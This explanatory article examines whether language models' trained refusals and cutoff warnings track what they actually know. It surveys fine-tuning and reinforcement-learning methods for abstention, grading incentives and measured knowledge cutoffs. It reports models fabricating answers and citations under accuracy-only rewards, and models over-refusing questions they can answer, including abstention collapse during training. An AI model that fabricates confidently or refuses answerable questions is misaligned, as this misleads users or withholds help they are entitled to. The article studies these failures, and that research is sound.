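# Why Language Models' Trained Disclaimers Do Not Become General Awareness of Uncertainty

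## What is a trained disclaimer, and what would it mean for a model to know its limits?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An assistant will sometimes respond to a question with "I don't know", hedge its answer, or warn that its knowledge stops at a certain date. A trained disclaimer is a refusal, hedge or warning of this kind that developers taught the model to give after its basic training. It might reflect what the model can and cannot answer, or it might be a surface template, a stock phrase that certain wording or topics trigger whether or not the model has the answer.

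Suppose a user asks an assistant about an election held last week. The assistant replies that the election may have taken place after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and suggests a web search. The user then asks for the title of a little-known scientist's doctoral dissertation, and the assistant fluently gives a wrong title with no warning. Both answers are outside the model's knowledge, but only the election question includes a date.

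The scene combines two real cases. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for conversations in the Claude apps, puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of June 2026 and asks the model to flag news that may be later. The dissertation comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which reports that a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation and gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

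Anthropic's instructions cover the dissertation too. Where the model has no real basis for a name, figure or fact, it should answer that it doesn't know "rather than guessing". This rule is much harder to follow than the cutoff rule. For the cutoff rule, the model can compare two dates it has as text, one in the question and one in its instructions. For the no-basis rule, it has to detect a gap in what it learned, and nothing in the conversation shows where the gaps are. Tech.co, in *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, reported an older rule that falls between these two in difficulty. In July 2024 the prompts for Anthropic's larger models let Claude warn of "hallucination", the field's word for confident invention, on questions about very obscure people, objects or topics. A question's wording often hints that its topic is obscure, but a topic obscure to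 most people can still be well covered in one model's training data.

### Where disclaimers come from

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. As OpenAI points out, this text has no true-or-false labels, so the model learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like without any label to distinguish the right date from a plausible one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. If some of those responses are "I don't know", the model learns to produce the phrase after similar prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collects thousands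 of refusals from public SFT and RL datasets, and says that models learn to refuse in these later stages rather than in pretraining.

Neither stage guarantees a link between the phrase and a gap in the model's knowledge. A person who writes "I don't know" as the response to a training prompt may not know whether the model could have answered it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness in RL. If only correct answers earn reward, even a guess at an unknown birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining. Developers can change this by giving an abstention a reward *c* between 0 (the reward for an error) and 1 (the reward for a correct answer). A model with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* on average by answering and *c* by abstaining, so it does best to answer when *p* is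 above *c*. But a model can learn that rule only if something inside it varies with *p*.

A system prompt such as Anthropic's gives the model instructions at the time of use without changing the model itself. How the model responds to those instructions depends on its post-training (the stages after pretraining), so both the system prompt and post-training may contribute to a cutoff warning in a finished product.

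### Which refusals concern knowledge

Assistants also refuse some requests that they could fulfil, for safety or policy reasons. A model that declines to write a lock-picking tutorial, for example, may well have the information. Von Recum and colleagues separate these "should not" refusals from "cannot" refusals. Anthropic's instructions also put the two under different headings, with weapons and malicious code in one place and the knowledge cutoff and missing facts in another. "Should not" refusals are outside the question here.

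Even among the "cannot" refusals, only some concern the limits of a model's knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by whether the response cites capacity, policy or ethics as its justification. Their capacity group includes knowledge limits, but also missing tools and the model's lack of a body or feelings. They define the group by a *claimed* lack of capability, and a response that claims ignorance does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

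This leaves abstention in a narrow sense, which is declining to answer because this model lacks the answer or because nobody could give one. *Know Your Limits*, by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the word more broadly to include refusals over human values, but its formal scheme is useful because it gives each reason for abstaining its own function. Answerability is a function *a*(*x*) of the question *x* alone, while confidence is a function *c*(*x*, *y*) of the question and the model's particular response *y*. We can therefore determine whether a question is answerable without looking at any model, but we have to look at a model to determine its confidence.

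An unknown question has an answer that the model lacks, while an unanswerable question has no answer as posed, because a premise is false or information is missing. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes a closely related distinction. It represents a piece of knowledge *k* by the set *Q* of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. The knowledge is a "model-specific unknown" if, for every pair in *Q*, the model's probability of giving the answer is below a threshold. It is a "model-agnostic unknown" if *Q* is empty, because no human has the knowledge either.

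Examples from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) show how much the two kinds can differ. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. Even a model that could recite every release date should ask which film the user means, and it can recognize the need to ask from its knowledge of films, without assessing its own ignorance. The other pair of questions asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The paper classifies the question about the invented novel as missing model knowledge, although by the definition above it is unanswerable, since nobody wrote the book. Both classifications are reasonable, because the premise is false, but the model's only hint of this is that it has learned nothing about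 such a book, which would also be true of a real novel that its training data never mentioned.

This matters for reading the evidence because many experiments test only unanswerable questions. Among the datasets that Wen and colleagues list, SQuAD2 pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer, and SelfAware collects questions that have no answer. RealTimeQA, which asks about current events, and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, come closer to testing what a given model has not learned. A model could do well on SQuAD2 by reading carefully and still make up dissertations. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, is motivated by the concern that good behaviour on unanswerable inputs does not necessarily show how a model handles rare but real ones.

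### The boundary, and three questions about it

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) measure this boundary by having the model pick its most probable word at every step, with no random sampling. A question is inside the boundary if the resulting answer is right. This test is quick and gives the same result every time, but they acknowledge that it is rough, since another way of choosing words might have produced a better answer.

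Phrasing also makes it hard to tell what a model knows. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classes knowledge as "prompt-sensitive" if a model reproduces it under some phrasings but not others. If a model fails once to produce a fact, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have needed a different wording.

With the boundary in place, "does the model know its limits?" breaks up into three questions that experiments can address:

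1. Does the model carry a signal of what it does not know, some internal quantity that differs between questions on either side of the boundary?
2. Do its words follow that signal, so that disclaimers appear where the signal marks a likely error?
3. Do they still follow it on questions unlike the training examples, in other topics, other formats and other kinds of gap?

General uncertainty awareness is a tendency to signal doubt wherever the model is likely to be wrong. It requires an internal signal of likely error, disclaimers that track that signal, and a link between the two that holds across subjects. Without the signal, a model could learn only stock disclaimers, however good its training data. A model could also have a good signal that its disclaimers don't reflect. Or its disclaimers could track the signal on the trivia questions used for fine-tuning, while it still states guesses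 about case law with confidence. A model "knows its limits" in this sense if its disclaimers rise and fall with its chance of error, whether or not it holds beliefs about itself.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty about a question, measured before it has written anything, from its uncertainty about a particular answer it has already produced. A hedge at the end of a response can draw on both, but an "I don't know" at the start can draw only on uncertainty about the question.

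### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart on everyday questions. Most questions about last week's news are beyond what the model knows, so a model that reacts to recent dates and a model that detects gaps in its own knowledge will give mostly the same warnings. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to vary a question's wording while holding constant whether the model knows the answer, or the reverse.

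| Test | Example | Surface template predicts | Knowledge boundary predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording changes, knowledge does not | "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "As of today, what is the current capital of Australia?" | A cutoff warning appears along with "today" and "current" | No disclaimer on either version |
| Knowledge changes, wording does not | One question about a minor novel goes to a model that has learned the author's name and to a model that has not | Both models answer, or both abstain | Only the model without the name abstains |

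Both tests are hard to run cleanly. Rewording a question can change whether the model answers it correctly, and a disclaimer that changes along with accuracy isn't evidence of a template. The experimenter therefore has to check the answers to both versions as well as the disclaimers. Comparing two models works only if they had the same disclaimer training. A simpler design keeps one model and swaps one name in a fixed sentence, as with *Pride and Prejudice* and *Starlight Reverie*, though this still changes the wording slightly. A model could also pass the swap test by learning to abstain whenever a name looks unfamiliar. It would then fail on an obscure fact about a famous person, where the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer.

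The hypotheses are also two ends of a scale. A disclaimer can depend partly on the word "current" and partly on a real gap in the model's knowledge. Both tests will then shift the abstention rate, and the important result is how far each one shifts it.

### Measuring disclaimers

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and gets each of those 60 right whenever it attempts it. The model abstains on 30 questions, and 20 of those abstentions are justified because it would have answered wrong.

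| | Model answers | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the knowledge boundary | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Outside the knowledge boundary | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, here 70%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong (20 of 70, or about 29%). Over-refusal is the rate at which the model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly (10 of 60, or about 17%). Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that are on questions the model would have gotten wrong (20 of 30, or about 67%). Abstention recall is the share of all such questions on which the model abstains (20 of 40, or 50%).

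Risk means little without coverage, because a model that abstains on everything makes no errors but is useless. The fair comparison for this model is one that abstains on 30 questions at random. On average, that model would get 42 of the remaining 70 questions right and 28 wrong, so its risk would stay at 40%. This model's risk falls from 40% to 29% because its disclaimers fall on questions it would get wrong more often than random abstentions would.

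The measured over-refusal rate also depends on how we decide which questions the model should answer. To find the 10 undeserved abstentions, an experimenter has to make the model answer the questions it declined and check which answers are right. Wen and colleagues' scheme instead uses a human label on each question. Suppose all 100 questions have well-documented answers and are therefore labeled as questions the model should answer. All 30 abstentions then count as mistakes, and the over-refusal rate is 30%, although 20 of them spared the user a wrong answer.

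These figures treat every response as either an answer or an abstention, but many responses with disclaimers don't fit neatly into either category. "I can't be sure, but I suppose it was 1962" both abstains and answers, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. A cutoff warning often accompanies a full answer. Researchers have to decide how to count such cases in each experiment, and their choice can change a model's measured coverage considerably.

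Other measures apply to confidence estimators, which are procedures that score how likely the model is to answer a question correctly or how likely a given answer is to be right. An estimator is well calibrated if its scores match how often the model is right, so about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% should be correct. AUROC measures how well the scores rank questions inside the boundary above those outside it. In the example, pairing each of the 40 questions outside the boundary with each of the 60 inside it gives 2,400 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the estimator gives the outside question the lower score, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

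An estimator can be good on one of these measures and bad on the other. One that assigns 60% confidence to all 100 questions is perfectly calibrated here, because the model answers 60 of them correctly, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Another might assign 99% to every question the model can answer and 98% to every question it cannot. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because the answers it gives 98% confidence are all wrong.

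AUROC also lets us compare the model's words and its internal signal on one scale. We can treat the abstentions in the table as a crude estimator that shows doubt on 30 questions and none on the other 70. In 1,000 of the 2,400 pairs, the model abstains only on the question outside the boundary, and in 1,200 it treats both questions alike. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,000 + 600) / 2,400, or about 0.67. If a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scored 0.90 on the same questions, those activations would contain much more information about the gaps in the model's knowledge than its disclaimers convey.

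## How is a model taught to say "I don't know"?

An assistant can go through ordinary fine-tuning and still almost never abstain. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched responses from Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure", and found very few responses that contained one. Developers who want more abstention can include refusals in the supervised fine-tuning examples, or use reinforcement learning that scores abstaining higher than a bad guess.

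### Writing refusals into the examples

Ordinary fine-tuning data pair every question with a correct answer, including questions that the model cannot answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches a model to guess, because it never sees an example in which someone admits to not knowing. Their method fits the examples to what the model already knows:

1. The pretrained model answers each training question once.
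2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer. Questions that the model got right go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.
3. The researchers add a follow-up to every example, asking whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The target response is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
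4. They fine-tune the model on the extended examples.

Fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *P* over the words of the target, where *P* is the probability the model gives each word after everything before it. A target word with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer and the final phrase, not the question. Training therefore makes "unsure" more likely after the questions the model got wrong and "sure" more likely after the others.

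The reference answer stays in the example even for the uncertain set. If the model answered 1958 and the reference answer is 1962, the new example contains "1962", then the follow-up, then "I am unsure". Because "I am sure" and "I am unsure" both come after correct answers in training, the model cannot learn which one to use from whether the answer is right. It has to use something in the question, or how weakly its earlier training supports the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty.

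Cheng and colleagues use replacement for their "Idk" dataset, which they built from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They sample ten responses to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, and a program checks whether each response contains the reference answer. This check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. If enough of the ten responses are correct, the training target is one of them. Otherwise, the target is a fixed refusal that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The researchers can choose how many must be correct, but their default is all ten, so a single wrong response makes the refusal the target.

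That choice changes the labels a great deal. Suppose each sampled response to a question has the same chance of being right, independently of the others:

| Chance that one response is right | Chance of a "known" label from one response | Chance of a "known" label if all ten must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | almost 0 |

If questions are sorted by a single response each, lucky guesses put some of them in the wrong set. If all ten of ten responses must be correct, about two thirds of the questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time get a refusal as their training target. The training data then contains some over-refusal before the model has generalized anything.

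Cheng and colleagues also found over-refusal. After SFT, the model declined many more questions whose answers it did not know, but it also declined some whose answers it did know. They reduced the problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They paired a correct answer with a less-preferred refusal when the model knew the answer, and a refusal with one of the model's less-preferred wrong answers when it did not. SFT uses only good responses, whereas DPO also trains the model against refusing questions it can answer. Across their methods, the model correctly answered or justifiably refused up to 78.96% of the test questions.

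Both versions so far need reference answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested one that sorts the questions without them. The model answers each question ten times, and they compute the entropy of the answers, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. The entropy ranges from 0 when all ten answers are identical to about 2.3 when all ten are different. They assign "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy. This generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original method did, but a model that could answer 90% of the questions would still learn to say it is unsure about half of them, and a mistake that it repeats ten times counts as certain.

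### Labels for one checkpoint

A refusal label records what one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at some point in training, could do when researchers tested it, so Cheng and colleagues call their dataset "model-specific". Llama-2-70b-chat, a larger model in the same family, needs its own dataset. Training it on the smaller model's labels would teach it to answer "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly.

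Labels can also become outdated for a single model. In the original R-Tuning examples, the model trains on the correct answers to questions it missed, so it may learn some of those answers while it learns to say it is unsure of them. Any later training that adds or erases facts changes what the model knows again, but the old examples still mark the same questions for refusal.

The supervised recipe was still in use in 2026, and it still had these problems. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual labels as noisy near the boundary, because a model can guess correctly or can know an answer but give it in a format that the grader rejects. The paper's method uses a probe to find the ambiguous examples and leaves them out. Its evaluation still takes the boundary from the initial model. The results table sorts test questions by whether the initial model answered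 them correctly and by whether the fine-tuned model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. The cell for questions that the initial model missed and the fine-tuned model gets right is blank, so the scores don't count facts that the model learned during fine-tuning.

### What companies have documented

Companies generally publish less than academics about which questions get a refusal. In *Gemini* (2023), Google describes training its models to hedge on "unanswerable" prompts. On Google's own test, accurate hedging rose from 0% to 69.3% by the end of post-training. The test covers only unanswerable prompts, not questions about ordinary facts that a model doesn't know.

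Google took the same approach with its smaller open models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that adding data to encourage hedging, refusals and attribution to the supplied text improved factuality scores without lowering other scores. The report does not explain how the questions were selected, but it does state that a larger "teacher" model wrote most of the fine-tuning responses. If the teacher also wrote the hedges, they may reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge, while the smaller model has many gaps that the teacher does not.

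Meta's documented method is much closer to the academic one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than give it new knowledge. Developers take a passage from the pretraining data, have Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and sample several answers. Llama 3 then grades the answers against the passage. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, and developers train the model to give that refusal. Since the questions come from the pretraining data, these refusals cover facts that the model has seen but cannot reliably produce.

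A more recent statement, from OpenAI in September 2025, gives results rather than a method. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 52% | 1% |
| Answers correctly | 22% | 24% |
| Answers wrongly | 26% | 75% |

The newer model is two points less accurate but makes about a third as many errors. More than half of the answers it gives are still wrong (26 of 48), so it still guesses often. Which model is better depends on how abstentions and errors are valued, and in RL the developer has to assign a number to each.

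### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores *a*, and an error scores −*k*. A model that has probability *p* of being right scores on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*

if it answers, and *a* if it abstains. Answering pays when *p*(1 + *k*) − *k* is greater than *a*, which means when

***p* > (*a* + *k*) / (1 + *k*)**.

The earlier rule, that the model should answer when *p* exceeds the reward for abstaining, is the case where *k* = 0. The table shows how much the threshold can change across three scoring schemes. Its last two columns apply each scheme to a guess at a stranger's birthday (*p* = 1/365) and a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question (*p* = 0.25).

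| Correct / abstain / error | Threshold | Birthday | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 1 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 | Abstain | Guess |

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, abstaining earns more on average than guessing, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But if it has no idea which of four options is correct, guessing earns more, because a random pick is right a quarter of the time.

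Rewarding abstention and penalizing errors can have the same effect on an ideal test-taker. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that an abstention reward of *t* sets the same confidence threshold for answering as an error penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). A reward of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of about 0.11, and a reward of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

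In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% to 22%. If each abstention earns 0.1 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by about 27 points to 24 per 100 questions, and even 0.04 points would put it ahead. If each error instead loses a point and abstentions earn nothing, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, so both would have done better by abstaining on every question.

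### The argument from grading incentives

Most tests of language models give credit only for correct answers. The full version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by OpenAI and an academic co-author, proves that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. This is because an abstention always earns nothing, while at least one answer has some chance of being right. The paper also examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each item right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an abstention may score below a "fair" response containing false claims.

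Kalai and colleagues conclude from this that confident guessing persists because the field rewards it, and that adding a few specialized hallucination tests won't help while the main leaderboards stay as they are. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues argue that companies choose their data, architectures and algorithms partly to raise benchmark scores, so they tend to keep techniques that make a model guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in RL. If a reward model scores confidence and detail more highly than accuracy, training directly pushes the language model towards detailed fabrication.

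To test part of the proposed link, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple fix for guessing to four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With the fix, a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The researchers scored each model with and without the fix, first by ordinary accuracy and then by a rule, stated in the prompt, that was equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per error.

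| | Accuracy, without → with the fix | Stated penalty of 1, without → with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix reduces errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from using the fix, though it does not show that the scores are why the models guess.

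A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the right one or because training rewarded it for answering. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, presses the objection that the original argument includes both causes but no experiment to separate them. Naboulsi tried to separate them by asking for citations on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Some questions concerned real but obscure works, and others had no correct citation. A model can rarely produce a correct citation for either kind, so its ability is about the same on both, but the honest response differs.

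Across twelve checkpoints of openly available models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. The rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest, and adding three more checkpoints did not change this. A general rise fits the incentive account, but it could also occur because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and the instruction was to supply citations. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between these explanations.

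### Telling the model the score

The threshold formula assumes a test-taker who knows the scoring rule and acts on it. OpenAI therefore proposes putting the rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because errors lose 3 points. The same model could then guess in an exam and abstain when a mistake would be serious.

Current models follow such instructions only partly. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested eleven models on 1,273 medical questions that included "I don't know" as an option, under five penalty conditions, and none ever chose it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, several of the models responded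 to the penalty, and GPT-4o abstained on about 21% of questions when the penalty for an error was 100 points. The researchers suggest that harder questions make uncertainty more visible to a model.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that abstains well when the prompt contains a penalty still needs a default for the many conversations without one.

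### When the penalty is part of training

Developers can instead build the penalty into the RL reward, so that the model learns from it without reading it. Unlike fixed refusal labels, this reward keeps up with changes in what the model knows, because a grader scores the current model's own answers. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can miss the threshold badly.

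The formula describes an agent that compares two options and picks the better one, whereas RL makes many small adjustments to the probability of each response. In Che and colleagues' simplified model, the probability of answering is σ(*v*), where *v* is a learned number and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward changes *v* by an amount proportional to σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)). As the model stops answering, σ(*v*) approaches 0 and so does this change. Developers normally add a KL penalty to the training objective, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The penalty's effect on *v* contains the same factor, so it shrinks at the same time, and a model that has stopped answering can stay that way for a very long time.

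The collapse starts when answering every question loses points on average. Suppose the error penalty is 9 for the model in the earlier example, which can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it answers everything, its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, compared with 0 if it answers nothing. Ideally, it would keep answering the 60. But the decision to answer depends on features that the questions share, so adjustments that suppress wrong answers also suppress right ones. The collapse would not happen if each question had its own *v*. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from −3 towards 0, which looks like progress to the developer.

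Che and colleagues' proofs do not fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the same parameters produce both answers and refusals, so their training experiments matter more here. Within ten training steps, the penalty for errors made a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstain on questions it could demonstrably still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered from this collapse into abstention, as their theory allows. Because these experiments change the reward during training, they leave little doubt that the reward can control how often a model abstains. However, they test the effect of penalizing errors, not whether accuracy-only rewards produced the guessing in today's assistants.

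Group normalization, a common step in RL, can also change the threshold the developer set. The model gives *G* responses to the same question, and the training program subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose only one of the *G* responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions worth 0. The answer's normalized score is then +√(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion. A penalty of 4.5 should give a threshold of 0.82, but once the model rarely answers, that penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

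### What the score leaves open

Even when training goes as planned, the score depends only on the responses. Imagine a training set with 500 questions about capital cities, which the model can answer, and 500 about the birthdays of minor athletes, which it can't. One policy abstains whenever a question asks for an athlete's birthday, and another abstains whenever the model's recall of the answer is weak. The two policies respond identically to every question in the set, so they have the same SFT loss and earn the same reward for any values of *a* and *k*.

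Real training sets mix topics and difficulty more thoroughly, so a policy based on recall can score higher. Suppose the model knows 20% of the athletes' birthdays, and a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering every birthday question scores −0.6 on average, abstaining on all of them scores 0, and answering only the known ones scores 0.2. The crude rule of abstaining on every athlete's birthday therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, and only the last quarter comes from distinguishing known birthdays from unknown ones. The training signal determines which responses score well on the training questions, but not which internal feature should produce them.

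## Do cutoff-date warnings track what the model knows?

A model may give a cutoff warning because it follows a simple rule about dates or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. To find out which, researchers compare the model's stated and measured cutoffs. The stated cutoff is the date the developer or the model gives for the end of the training data. The measured cutoff is the date after which the model's accuracy on dated facts falls towards chance. If warnings track knowledge, they should become common at the measured cutoff, even when the stated cutoff is a year later. They should also appear for questions about earlier facts that the model never learned.

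### Where the stated date comes from

A developer can put the date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* includes a July 2024 prompt that also told the model, which had an August 2023 cutoff, to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these prompts do not apply to the company's API, through which other software sends questions to the model. Unless an API user supplies a date, the model has to produce one from its training.

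In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how training supplies a closely related date, the year a model gives as the current one. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's answer depended heavily on the wording of the question, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every wording, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with every year in the examples moved forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

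The verb tenses that the same models predict separately indicate where their pretraining text ends. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", but with a late enough year it predicts "is" or "will". Across 13 models without fine-tuning, the year of this switch differed from the true end of the data by about ten months on average. The cutoff year a model declares does not seem to depend on this switch. When a system prompt named a different year, a version of OLMo 2 trained with such prompts declared exactly that year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7%. The separation is weaker in some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose tenses shifted to match the named year in 53% of cases.

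Models may also learn a cutoff date from text about other assistants. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked more than 30 models for their cutoffs. Grok-4 from xAI, Nova Pro from Amazon and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 all gave October 2023, which is the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, the cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5. The most likely explanation is that their training data contain many statements by or about ChatGPT, although the study did not test this.

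### Why knowledge thins out early

A stated cutoff date, even when correct, marks only the end of data collection. People keep writing about an event for years, so an event from a month before the cutoff will usually appear in far fewer training documents than one from three years earlier.

Old text in the training data adds to the problem, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on each version. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, so the month with the lowest average perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia the model fits best. For three families of models trained on the Pile, which includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, that month was March 2020. For the RedPajama model, it was in 2019, even though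 the training data include a March 2023 copy.

The researchers searched the training data for the cause. Each new release of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the web text for training, includes much old material. The programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of documents matching Wikipedia articles are versions from before 2023. The model trained on outdated versions of an article repeatedly and on the current version perhaps once.

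Some developers now acknowledge this thinning. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff as well as the date its training data ends. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data through July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable through January 2025. In Anthropic's 2026 model overview, the two dates are zero to five months apart.

### Measuring the boundary with questions

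Perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, and a model can predict an article well without being able to answer questions about it, so Pęzik and colleagues test the model's answers instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, and kept the 1,713 whose answers they judged unpredictable, about seven for each week. They instruct the tested model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. Another model grades each response from 0 to 2 against the reference answer.

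An algorithm then divides the scores, in date order, into segments. It chooses dividing dates that keep the scores in each segment close to that segment's average, with a penalty for each added date so that it doesn't split the series at every small fluctuation. A dividing date where the average drops sharply is a candidate for the measured cutoff.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | "I don't know" rate after the last drop |
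|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The models differ widely in the last column. Past the point where their knowledge runs out, GPT-4o declines nearly every question, while Gemma 3 4B answers nearly all of them, mostly incorrectly. So a lack of knowledge is not enough by itself to make a model give a disclaimer.

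Grok-4's disclaimers also do not follow its stated cutoff. That cutoff is October 2023, but the model declined only 6.5% of questions about events before its first drop in November 2024. If it had compared each event's date with that cutoff, it would have declined a year's worth of questions that it mostly answered correctly.

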